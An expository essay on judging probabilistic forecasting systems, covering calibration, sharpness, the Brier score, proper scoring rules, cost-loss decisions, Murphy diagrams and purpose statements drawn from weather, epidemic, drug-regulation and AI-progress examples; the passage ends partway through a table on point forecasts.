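# Setting Success Criteria for Forecasting Systems According to Their Purpose

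## What it means for a forecast to be good

A probabilistic forecasting system is any repeatable way of producing probabilities about future events. Examples include a weather model that gives a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow, a panel of experts who pool their estimates, a betting market whose prices people read as probabilities, and an AI program that answers questions about next year's elections. Meteorologists, who issue forecasts every day and soon learn what happened, worked out much of the vocabulary for judging such systems. They also found that a forecast can be good by one standard and poor by another. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists and their colleagues, gives two examples. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value, because it will almost always come true but hardly anybody can use it. In the opposite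 case, a computer model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region, and storms form there but not at the predicted spots. Most standard scores would rate that forecast as poor, but it would still be useful to a forecaster who has to decide whether to warn the public.

A single outcome seldom shows whether a probability forecast was good. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been exactly right, because dry days follow a correct 70 percent forecast three times in ten. One outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 60 percent, another gives it 80 percent, and it happens. The outcome favours the higher figure by odds of only 4 to 3, which is very weak evidence. But if both give the same figures for a hundred independent events, and 80 of them happen, the outcomes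 favour the 80 percent forecaster by about 9,400 to one. It therefore makes sense to grade a system over many forecasts. Even then, nobody can check the forecasts against the correct probabilities, because forecasters have measurements only of "the one thing that happened", as the essay *Predictability past, predictability present* puts it.

### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three things people mean when they call a forecast good. *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. *Quality* is the match between forecasts and what then happens. *Value* is the benefit, financial or otherwise, that people gain by using the forecast to make decisions.

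Consistency fails when, say, a forecaster who thinks rain has a 50 percent chance announces 20 percent in the hope of a better score. The example comes from Wilson and Ebert, two meteorologists, and the trade's name for the practice is hedging. Murphy also counted a flat "it will rain" from somebody who is unsure as inconsistent. In a passage that Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes, Murphy called the habit of ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency". Consistency is the only kind of goodness that lies wholly in the forecaster's hands, and outsiders can rarely check it. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City and could report nothing about consistency, since they had no access to what the forecasters had privately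 thought. (With a simple statistical model there is no private thought to compare, and the issue arises only when a person adjusts the output before publishing it.)

Quality is easier to observe, but it has many aspects. Someone who forecasts the yearly average temperature every day will be right on average but badly wrong in January and July. Two forecasters can also have the same average error of 1 degree over ten days if one misses by 1 degree every day and the other is perfect on nine days but misses by 10 degrees on the last. The root mean squared error, which squares the errors before averaging them and then takes the square root, is 1 degree for the steady forecaster and 3.16 for the erratic one. Brooks and Doswell thought most users would be better off with the ten small errors, so in this case the choice of measure determines whether the scores reflect a difference that matters to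 users.

A forecast's value depends as much on the user as on the forecast. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote Murphy's line that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value". They gain value by influencing decisions. In *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks (1998) imagine a weather service that is always wrong, so that whenever it forecasts rain, the day is dry. Its accuracy is terrible, but any reasonably bright customer would find it very useful, because they could simply prepare for the opposite.

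That case is contrived, as they admit, but accuracy can also rise while value falls in ordinary cases. Suppose a year has 105 wet days, and a service forecasts rain on 120 days and is right on 82 of them (made-up numbers from *Forecast verification*). The service catches 78 percent of the wet days, and 32 percent of its rain forecasts are false alarms. If it forecast rain every day, it would catch 100 percent of the wet days, an improvement by that measure, but 71 percent of its forecasts would be false alarms. A builder who sends the crew home whenever rain is forecast would get no work done. Murphy's more general point is that quality and value are not linearly related, and that value may even fall as quality rises unless all aspects of quality are considered.

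### Calibration and sharpness

Two of those aspects matter most for probabilities. A system has good *calibration* if events to which it gives probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time. In an example from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), 30 percent of the events that a forecaster rates at 30 percent should occur in the long run. The 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) were poorly calibrated. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80 percent or more, it rained half the time. When they gave it 40 to 59 percent, it rained 29 percent of the time. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their probabilities were too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

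Good calibration is not hard to get, however. Where rain falls on 30 percent of days, a forecaster can say "30 percent" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, as long as the climate holds steady. Meteorologists call this forecast "climatology". It can't help anyone choose a day for a wedding, because it is the same for every day.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) showed how easily such a forecaster can pass for an expert. In its simulation, a computer drew a number to represent the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster knew the state and issued the correct curve. A climatological forecaster ignored the state and issued the same long-run curve every time, about 1.4 times as wide. Two more forecasters knew the state but distorted their curves in set ways.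 After 10,000 rounds, all four passed a standard calibration check, which tests whether outcomes land equally often in equally probable parts of the forecast curve.

The ideal forecaster differs from the climatological one in *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. For a yes/no event, sharpness is how far the probabilities lie from 50 percent. It depends only on the forecasts and not on the outcomes, so it has no value by itself. Someone who answers every question with 0 or 100 percent is as sharp as possible, even if every answer is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed making forecasts as sharp as calibration allows.

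The rule needs some care when events are rare. If frost strikes on 1 night in 100, a forecast of "1 percent" every night is well calibrated and far from the middle, but it does not distinguish one night from another. The Sahara forecast has the same problem. *Forecast verification* uses a separate term, resolution, for the ability to sort occasions into groups in which the event turns out to be more or less common. A constant forecast has no resolution, however extreme its number.

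### The Brier score

It is convenient to have one number that responds to both calibration and sharpness. The most widely used is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau, who published it in the 1950 paper. For *n* forecasts $p_i$, with each outcome $x_i$ recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is the average squared gap:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

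Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 1, and "50 percent" every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Here is an invented working week:

| Day | Stated chance of rain | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | rain (1) | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 0.7 | rain (1) | 0.09 |
| Wednesday | 0.4 | rain (1) | 0.36 |
| Thursday | 0.2 | dry (0) | 0.04 |
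| Friday | 0.1 | dry (0) | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.51, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.102. Wednesday accounts for most of the total because squaring gives large misses more weight. Whether 0.102 is good depends on the baseline, a simple forecast that the system should beat.

Brier made such a comparison with ten real forecasts, in a period when it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.095, while forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain on all ten occasions would have scored 0.21. (Brier reported 0.19 and 0.42 because his original formula counts "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every score.) The constant forecast matches the frequency of rain, and no other constant would have scored better on those ten occasions, but its score is still more than twice as bad. The forecasters did better because they distinguished occasions when rain was more likely from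 those when it was less likely.

The share of rainy days caught is an easy figure to inflate, as the service that forecast rain every day showed, and one might hope that a sounder score would bring quality and value back together. The Brier score does not manage it. Suppose that thirty nights fall into three groups, and that two forecasting services, A and B, can each see only part of the pattern:

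| Sky | Nights | Frosts | Chance given by A | Chance given by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Broken cloud | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Clear | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 |

Both services are perfectly calibrated, but A is sharper and has a much better Brier score (0.06 against 0.16). Suppose a fruit grower can protect trees from frost by spraying them with water, and would lose twenty times the cost of a night's spraying if frost struck unprotected trees. Spraying pays for this grower whenever the chance of frost exceeds 1 in 20, which is the cost-loss ratio (the cost of protecting divided by the loss it prevents). The grower sprays on all thirty nights with A's forecasts, but on only twenty with B's, skipping the ten overcast nights and still protecting the trees in every frost. B is therefore worth more to this grower despite its worse score, though A is worth more to a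 grower whose spraying costs 70 percent of the possible loss.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, a survey of methods for checking weather forecasts, treat the goal of sharpness subject to calibration as equivalent to Murphy's quality and value taken together. The frost example suggests that this is too strong when choosing between two imperfect systems, though it does hold for an ideal one. A service that could tell all three kinds of night apart would suit both growers at least as well as A or B, and Gneiting and colleagues cite a general result that every user prefers the ideal forecaster, whatever that user's costs and losses. Real systems fall short of the ideal in different situations, and users may prefer different systems because they care about different situations.

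### Why the score has to be proper

Brier also worried that scoring would affect how forecasters behave. They often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, so they may end up "playing the system". A *proper scoring rule* removes this incentive because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

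Absolute error, the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, looks like a harmless choice, and it is not proper. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 percent chance and reports some probability *p*. If it rains, which the forecaster expects with probability 0.7, the error is 1 − *p*. If it stays dry, the error is *p*. The expected error is therefore

$$0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$$

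which keeps falling as *p* rises. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, and a report of 1, which the forecaster does not believe, has an expected error of 0.30. With squared error the same two reports come out the other way round:

- honest report of 0.7: $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$
- exaggerated report of 1: $0.7 \times 0^2 + 0.3 \times 1^2 = 0.30$

In general, if a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected squared error is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term is uncertainty that the forecaster can't reduce by changing the report. The first is the error added by misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

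*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that when forecasts are scored by absolute error, the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. Forecasters who tried to optimize that score would publish only zeros and ones. A grower who needs to spray at a 5 percent risk of frost would then get a forecast of 0 on a night when the forecaster believed the risk was 40 percent.

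A proper score also partly solves the problem that Brooks and Doswell ran into. Outsiders still cannot see what a forecaster believes, but they can use a proper score to make stating that belief the best strategy, which is why Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen link proper scores to Murphy's consistency. This works only on forecasters who care about their average score. A forecaster who is more afraid of blame for one missed storm still has the same reason to misstate their beliefs. Requiring a proper score also doesn't determine which score to use, since, as Jolliffe and Stephenson note, infinitely many scoring rules are proper.

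## Stating what the system is for

The most sensible basis for choosing among proper scores is how people will use the forecasts, and it helps to write that use down before the first forecast arrives. A system's *intended purpose* is the question it has to answer, for whom, by when and for what decision. A *success criterion* is a rule, fixed in advance, for what result would count as the system doing its job. If nobody has stated a purpose, someone can later pick a criterion that the system happens to meet.

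The fruit grower from the frost example could state a purpose in six parts:

- **Event or quantity.** The temperature at the grower's own weather station falls below −2 °C between midnight and dawn. The word "frost" alone would leave room for argument, because grass can freeze on a night when the air among the branches does not.
- **User.** The forecast is for this grower, whose cost-loss ratio is 1 in 20, and not for growers in general.
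- **Decision.** The grower has to choose whether to spray tonight. If the grower would spray every night in April whatever the forecast, then the forecast has no decision to inform.
- **Horizon.** The forecast has to reach about twelve hours ahead.
- **Deadline.** The grower needs the answer by 6 p.m., when the workers go home. A perfect forecast at 9 p.m. is worthless.
- **Conditions of use.** The grower may rely on the system only in this valley, only in spring, and only while the station is sending readings.

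Each part of the stated purpose narrows the criterion. The event determines which outcomes to record, and the user's costs determine which errors matter most. The horizon and the conditions of use determine which forecasts belong in the test, since a good record at three hours ahead, or on another hillside, is weak evidence that the system will do this job well. The deadline also matters, because a late forecast is a failure for the grower. A Brier score averaged only over the forecasts that arrived on time would leave that failure out.

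### Two purposes behind one request

"Forecast AI progress" contains none of the six parts. Here are two invented customers who might both make that request:

| | Firm with a call centre | Government testing laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Event or quantity | Whether an AI system on sale by the end of 2028 can resolve 95 percent of the firm's recorded calls without help | The date when an AI model first beats the laboratory's hardest hacking test |
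| User | The head of operations | The laboratory's director |
| Decision | Renew the building's lease for five years, or rent by the year | When to start building a harder test, which takes 18 months |
| Horizon | About two years | Up to five years |
| Deadline | 1 March 2027 | The first day of each quarter |
| Conditions of use | Only for calls like the recorded ones | Only for planning work, not as evidence that a particular model is safe |

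Suppose the long lease would save the firm $300,000 if no such AI system arrives in time, and waste $300,000 if one does. The firm should sign if it thinks the chance of one arriving in time is below 50 percent. For the laboratory, being late is much worse than being early. It will accept a 10 percent risk of having no harder test ready, so it wants to know the date by which there is a 10 percent chance that a model will beat the current test. It will start work 18 months before that date.

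Suppose a forecasting system's median dates (those with even odds on either side) are as accurate as anyone could make them, but its ranges are too narrow. Of the AI capabilities it forecasts, 30 percent arrive before the date by which it gave them a 10 percent chance of arriving. This doesn't affect the firm, which only needs to know whether the median falls before or after the end of 2028. But the laboratory lacks a test three times as often as it planned. The laboratory should grade the system on how often capabilities arrive before those early dates, and also on how much unnecessary early work the dates cause. It needs the second measure because a laboratory that started work on every test today would rarely be late.

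### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Both customers want a *forecast*, a statement about what will happen, including how people respond to events. A minister who asks how much a new licensing rule would slow AI progress wants a *projection*, a statement about what would happen under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions occur. A *scenario* describes one possible course of events, often in detail, and need not include a probability. *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative about very rapid AI development, is an example.

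Grading a scenario as a forecast is a mistake. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has an 11 percent chance of coming true. It may still be useful if a planner learns from it that nobody has prepared for one of the steps.

Forecasts and projections are easy to confuse, and decision-makers needed both during the COVID-19 pandemic. The philosopher of science Eric Winsberg gives the example of a hospital that needs a forecast (he calls it a "prediction") to decide how many intensive-care beds to prepare. A government comparing possible restrictions needs projections. Imperial College London's epidemic model, known for the team's "Report 9", produced projections, and many people credit it with steering British policy away from business as usual.

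It is unfair to treat "if you do nothing, millions will die" as a forecast and say the model failed when the government acted and far fewer people died. But a condition like this can also make a bad model impossible to test. Report 9 limited its no-action figures to the unlikely case in which nobody imposed controls and nobody changed their behaviour spontaneously. People everywhere changed their behaviour at least a little, so the model's defenders could always reply that no real place met the condition. Winsberg grants that the reply is true but finds it "extremely convenient". The condition also made the figures less useful for choosing a policy. Without a lockdown, worried people would realistically have stayed at home anyway, and a projection that leaves this out overstates what the lockdown would achieve.

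Winsberg looked instead for places that came close to the condition. A Swedish group had run a closely related model for Sweden, and some American states, such as Florida, used only mild measures. In most of these cases, Winsberg judged the projections too pessimistic about both how many people would die and how soon. The comparison is rough because even mild measures depart from the condition, and the American part works only if the Imperial team meant its national projection to hold more or less evenly across the states. It is still a useful check on a projection whose exact conditions never held.

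Some writers have defended excessively pessimistic projections because they can change behaviour. Winsberg quotes one article saying that the early Imperial projections included worst cases to spur leaders into action, and another speculating that a wrong "doomsday prediction" might improve people's hygiene. Winsberg objects that building a model to persuade is circular, because people need the model to find out which policy is best and can't do that if its builders assumed the answer. Suppose that closing schools would do 100 units of harm and prevent 60, but a modeller who is already sure of the policy reports that it would prevent 150. The comparison then supports closing schools, even though doing so would cause more harm than it prevents. In Murphy's terms the projection lacks consistency. People outside the team will probably not notice, and they lose the chance to weigh the harms by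 their own values.

A projection also differs from a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. Cities tend to close schools when an outbreak is severe, so the probability of many deaths given that a city closes its schools may be high even if closing them saves lives. A mayor deciding whether to close the schools needs to know what the closure would change, and a purpose statement should make that need clear.

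### Procedures that start from use

Drug and bank regulators have made stating a model's purpose a formal procedure. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes seven steps for companies that use AI models to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the *question of interest*, the specific question or decision that the model will help with. It then defines the *context of use*: what it will model, how people will use the output, and what other evidence they will consult. Finally, it assesses the risk, plans its tests, carries them out, documents the results, and determines whether the model is adequate for that context.

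One of the FDA's two hypothetical examples involves a forecasting system. A drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from lab values and other baseline data, and to send low-risk participants home. The question of interest is which participants do not need to stay. The model has high influence because it alone determines the answer, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model's risk as high.

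In the other example, an AI system examines images of vials to check that they hold the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequences of a wrong decision are again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium. Since the FDA wants stricter pass marks for riskier uses, an error rate acceptable for the vials might be too high for the trial participants.

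A company whose model falls short can improve the model, test it more rigorously, or change the use, for instance by adding other evidence so that less depends on the model. When a person will work with the model, the FDA wants companies to evaluate the two together. That seems right for forecasting too, since a good probability is of little use to someone who misreads it.

The FDA's document was still a non-binding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), but a closely related guideline is final. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry associations, wrote it for computer modelling in drug development generally, including machine learning. The FDA issued its version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), as non-binding guidance in June 2026. The European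 Medicines Agency's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect in the European Union in July. Companies that follow the guideline state a question of interest and a context of use, define their technical criteria beforehand, and fill in a separate assessment table for each question. The separate tables make it harder to use a good result on one question as evidence on another.

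On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators also replaced SR 11-7, the letter under which banks had managed the risks of their statistical models for fifteen years. The new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to begin developing a model with "a clear statement of purpose", because that statement guides the later choice of data, methods and tests. It warns that an accurate model can still be very risky if a bank misapplies it, and says that a bank should consider further analysis before extending a model to a new use.

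The Federal Reserve and its partners do not enforce this advice, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so a bank that asks a language model for the chance of a recession has to rely on its own general controls. The consultancy KPMG reports in *Model Risk Management* that the regulators plan to ask the industry for information about these kinds of AI.

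### What buyers of weather forecasts wanted

Where no regulator asks for a statement of purpose, buyers and sellers may never agree on one. Mailier, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2006), in *Quality of Weather Forecasts*, surveyed British companies that sold weather forecasts and some of their customers. They defined quality as fitness for purpose, which is closer to what Murphy called value. In 16 of 18 responses, providers said they issued assessments of how good their forecasts were. But 9 of the 16 users said they received none, and only 6 said they received assessments they found useful. Mailier and colleagues pointed out that sellers, who usually assessed their own forecasts, could pick the measures that made those forecasts look good.

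Accuracy hardly mattered to some buyers. An insurance policy might require a business to use weather forecasts but not require the forecasts to be good, so the business could buy the cheapest. Media companies generally cared more about presentation. Energy companies used forecasts for more demanding purposes, and all six in the survey made their own quantitative assessments, compared with two of the six retailers.

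These figures can't be generalized to the whole market. Only 12 of the 25 providers contacted took part, 7 of the 18 responses came from departments of the national weather service, and some providers chose not to forward the invitation to their customers. The users who responded were not necessarily customers of the providers who responded, which may explain part of the difference between their accounts.

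At a workshop on the findings, several participants wanted providers to go further and build each user's decision into the assessment, or even send the user a decision instead of a probability. Some also sympathized with hedging in storm and flood warnings, where missing an event does so much harm. A purpose statement allows the same caution without a false number. The forecaster can report the 10 percent they actually believe, and the user can issue a warning whenever the probability is above 5 percent.

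### The dispute over funding for forecasting

In 2026 a dispute began over whether much of the work on forecasting has a purpose. It concerned prediction markets and forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and organisers score them. The critic who started it had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year. The critic wanted donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to stop funding the field, arguing that supporters of forecasting ask how they can use it to improve decisions when they should start with a problem and then look for the right tool.

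The critic's main evidence was that the movement had put nearly $100 million into forecasting, by the critic's estimate, but had no list of better decisions to compare with the hens it had freed from cages or the roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. The critic also argued that funders who badly needed answers would pay teams of forecasters or subsidise markets on important questions, but most of the money had gone to platforms and software.

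The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments and expert panels, replied that much of the influence on decisions is not public. According to the reply, the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and its staff have advised senior US national-security officials, but it can share few details. The public evidence is mostly citations in newspapers and in reports for policymakers. Outsiders can partly trace one decision. Forecasters in the institute's tournament on existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. The funder Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better tests, cited the tournament in its public announcement, and told the institute that the tournament had played a role.

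Citations show that people have read the forecasts, but not that they acted on them. The call for better tests is stronger evidence because it has a user, a decision and a public record, though it does not show that the funder would have decided otherwise without the tournament, or that the decision was a good one. The confidential cases weaken the critic's argument from silence, but they give outsiders little reason to believe in the benefits. The chief executive also conceded that the impact had fallen far short of early hopes, and that it was still hard to fit forecasts about policies to what decision-makers need. The charge therefore seems fair against any tournament question for which the organisers cannot name a user and a probability that would change what that user does. It is much less convincing against forecasts that a particular agency or company has asked for.

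A former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, who now runs a forecasting organisation, thought the problem starts earlier, because forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question while senior officials often do not know which risks to ask about. In this adviser's experience, officials care little about a small gain in accuracy, and probabilities help most when two people in the same room discover that theirs are 40 percentage points apart. Revealing disagreement is a legitimate purpose, but it needs its own success criterion because a Brier score would not measure it. One such criterion is how often the exercise uncovers a serious disagreement before the decision is made.

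## Choosing a score that matches the decision

Once a purpose statement names a user and a decision, the user's costs largely determine which score to use. They set the probability at which the user should act, and a forecast harms the user when it falls on the wrong side of that threshold. Meteorologists calculate the threshold with the *cost-loss model*, a simple account of someone deciding whether to pay for protection.

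Suppose protection costs *C* whether or not the event happens, and the event causes a loss *L* if it strikes someone unprotected. A user who protects pays *C* for certain. A user who does nothing loses *L* with probability *p*, which comes to *pL* on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper when

$$p > a, \quad \text{where } a = \frac{C}{L}$$

This is the cost-loss ratio, which was 0.05 for the fruit grower in the frost example. The rule assumes that protection works completely and that the user wants the lowest average cost. It also assumes that protecting doesn't affect whether the event happens, which is true of spraying trees but not of every decision.

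Even with perfect forecasts, the grower would have to pay for spraying on frosty nights. It therefore makes sense to judge a forecast only by the extra cost, compared with what a grower with perfect foresight would have paid. Economists call this extra cost *regret*. In units of *L*, a false alarm costs the grower *a*, while the grower with foresight pays nothing, so the regret is *a*. A miss costs the grower 1, while the grower with foresight pays *a*, so the regret is 1 − *a*. On every other night both pay the same, and the regret is zero.

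### The Brier score as an average over users

Now imagine that many users read the same forecast *p*. They all have the same loss at stake, and every cost-loss ratio between 0 and 1 is equally common among them. If the event happens, the users with ratios above *p* did not protect, and each has a regret of 1 − *a*. If it doesn't happen, the users with ratios below *p* protected for nothing, and each has a regret of *a*. Averaged over everybody, the regret is

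$$\int_p^1 (1-a)\,da = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \quad \text{if the event happens,} \qquad \int_0^p a\,da = \frac{p^2}{2} \quad \text{if it does not.}$$

Either way, the average regret of a population whose cost-loss ratios are evenly spread is half the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The Brier score is therefore twice that average.

For half of that population, protection costs more than half of what it would save, and only one member in twenty has a ratio as low as the fruit grower's. But people who buy frost or flood warnings probably cluster near the low end, because a warning is worth buying when protection is cheap and the loss it prevents is large.

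Other proper scores correspond to other populations of users, so choosing a proper score means choosing how much each kind of user counts. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) reviews a theorem that, under technical conditions, every proper score for yes/no events is a weighted average of regrets like these. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, weights users with ratio *a* in proportion to 1/(*a*(1 − *a*)). A user with a ratio of 0.01 therefore counts about 25 times as much as a user with a ratio of 0.5.

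### A worked example and the Murphy diagram

Suppose two systems forecast the same event over 100 days, and it happens on ten of them:

| System | Forecast | Days | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| A | 2/90 (about 0.022) | 90 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. A has a Brier score of about 0.036 and B has 0.080, so A looks more than twice as good.

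With A's forecasts, a user whose cost-loss ratio is 0.04 protects only on the ten days with a forecast of 0.8. The two false alarms add 0.04 each and the two misses add 0.96 each, for a total regret of 2.0. With B's forecasts, the same user protects on fifty days and never misses an event. The forty false alarms add 0.04 each, for a total regret of 1.6, so this user should buy B.

The same sums for other users give:

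| Cost-loss ratio | Total regret with A | Total regret with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.04 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ranking flips at 0.05, which is the fruit grower's ratio, so the grower would do equally well with either system. Users with lower ratios do better with B, and those with ratios between 0.05 and 0.8 do better with A. Above 0.8, the two systems are equally useful because neither ever gives a forecast high enough for these users to take protective action.

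A *Murphy diagram*, named after Allan Murphy, graphs this table for every possible ratio. The horizontal axis shows the user's ratio and the vertical axis shows the average regret per forecast, so lower is better. A's curve rises quickly, stays flat from about 0.022 to 0.8 and then falls to zero. B's curve starts lower but climbs to a peak four times as high, at a ratio of 0.2. The area under each curve is half that system's Brier score (Loveday and his co-authors double the penalties, so the area equals the full score). B has the lower curve only until the two cross at 0.05, and its advantage there is small, so it hardly affects the total area.

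If one system's curve lies below another's everywhere, that system scores better on every proper scoring rule, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, some proper scores favor one system and some favor the other. A still has the better logarithmic score here, 0.146 against 0.250, even though that score gives extra weight to low ratios. But for a supplier whose customers' ratios were all spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, average total regret would be 1.56 with A and 1.0 with B.

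Both systems are calibrated, so calibration can't settle the choice between them. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts are calibrated exactly when no user with bounded gains and losses could have done better by consistently reading them in some other way, such as treating every "20 percent" as "10 percent". This guarantee doesn't extend to comparisons between systems. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper score. A system's builders can therefore promise calibration without knowing who the users are, but to claim that their system beats another for a particular purpose, they need to know whose gains and losses matter.

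### Thunderstorms off northern Australia

Real forecasts cross in the same way. Loveday and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology graded thunderstorm forecasts for the tropical seas north of Australia between December 2022 and February 2023. Each forecast gave the chance of at least one lightning strike within 10 km of a point during a 24-hour period, and a network of more than 100 ground sensors recorded the strikes. They compared the bureau's automated forecasts with its official ones, which meteorologists produced by editing the automated forecasts. They also ran a newer automated system retrospectively for the same summer.

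For forecasts one day ahead, the official forecasts had a better Brier score than the older automated system, but the Murphy diagram showed that they were worse for users who act at a probability between 22 and 29 percent. The likely reason was that meteorologists regularly capped the published probability below 30 percent to agree with a separate outlook for emergency services, which described storms as "possible" when their chance was at least 10 but below 30 percent. The capping helped users who act at 30 percent or more and hurt those who act just below. Similar distortions could arise wherever a set probability triggers an action, as it may in AI companies' safety policies, if the forecasters also care about the action.

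The choice of score changed the ranking. When Loveday and colleagues gave equal weight to the outlook's two boundaries, 9.5 and 29.5 percent after rounding, and no weight to any other threshold, the older automated system scored slightly better than the official forecasts. If the upper boundary had been 30 percent, the official forecasts would have scored better however the two boundaries were weighted. The reversal was small and concerns one summer in one region. The newer system beat both the older system and the official forecasts on either score, so the bureau could choose it without deciding whose thresholds matter most.

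### When the user's bill is the score

Many decisions have more than two options, or losses that grow gradually. Forecasts for these decisions can still be scored by their consequences if someone can specify the loss from each action under each outcome. The grader finds the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast, then records the actual loss from that action once the outcome is known. The recorded loss is a proper score.

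Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, used this method to compare two weather models over Europe in 2021, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and a machine-learning model called ArchesWeatherGen. Each model produced 50 possible futures for every forecast, up to 15 days ahead. The standard score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the temperature be at or below *z*?" over every value of *z*.

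In the frost task, a simulated farmer decided whether to protect a crop. Raeth and Ludwig varied the temperature that kills the crop from −4 to 4 °C, and the cost of a missed frost relative to that of unnecessary protection. At 15 days ahead, the two models had similar CRPS results, but the machine-learning model lowered the farmer's costs by up to 15 percent for hardy crops, which only severe cold can kill, and raised them by up to 11 percent for sensitive crops. With the machine-learning model, the gap between the costs predicted from the forecasts and the farmer's actual costs was also up to 19 percent smaller for hardy crops and up to 15 percent larger for sensitive ones.

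In a second task, protecting the public from heat, the models also differed in ways that were not visible in the standard scores. At ten days ahead and for the highest danger temperatures, the machine-learning model lowered costs by up to 9 percent. The models differed little in a third task, in which a wind-farm operator had to promise an amount of power in advance and pay a penalty for any shortfall. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that this is because the operator's choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds, much as the CRPS does. If they are right, a general-purpose score is a reasonable substitute for the user's costs when the decision draws on the whole forecast, but a poor one when the decision depends on a narrow range of temperatures.

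The researchers invented the costs because they could find no published cost function for any weather-related decision. The percentages are the largest differences among many combinations of crop and cost, so they overstate what a typical farmer would notice. Each model was also scored against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which could account for some of the gap. The reversal between hardy and sensitive crops is more persuasive than any single figure, because a general advantage for one model would have appeared for both.

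### Forecasts that are a single number

Customers often want one number, such as next month's sales, instead of a set of probabilities. Asking for a "best guess" leaves it unclear which number they want. If sales are usually modest but occasionally enormous, the mean (the long-run average) is well above the median (which sales exceed half the time), and a forecaster could honestly report either.

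Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a very volatile asset price. A statistician knew how the computer generated the prices and always reported the correct mean. An optimist said 5 every day, and a pessimist said 0.05. These were their average errors by four common measures:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
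|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

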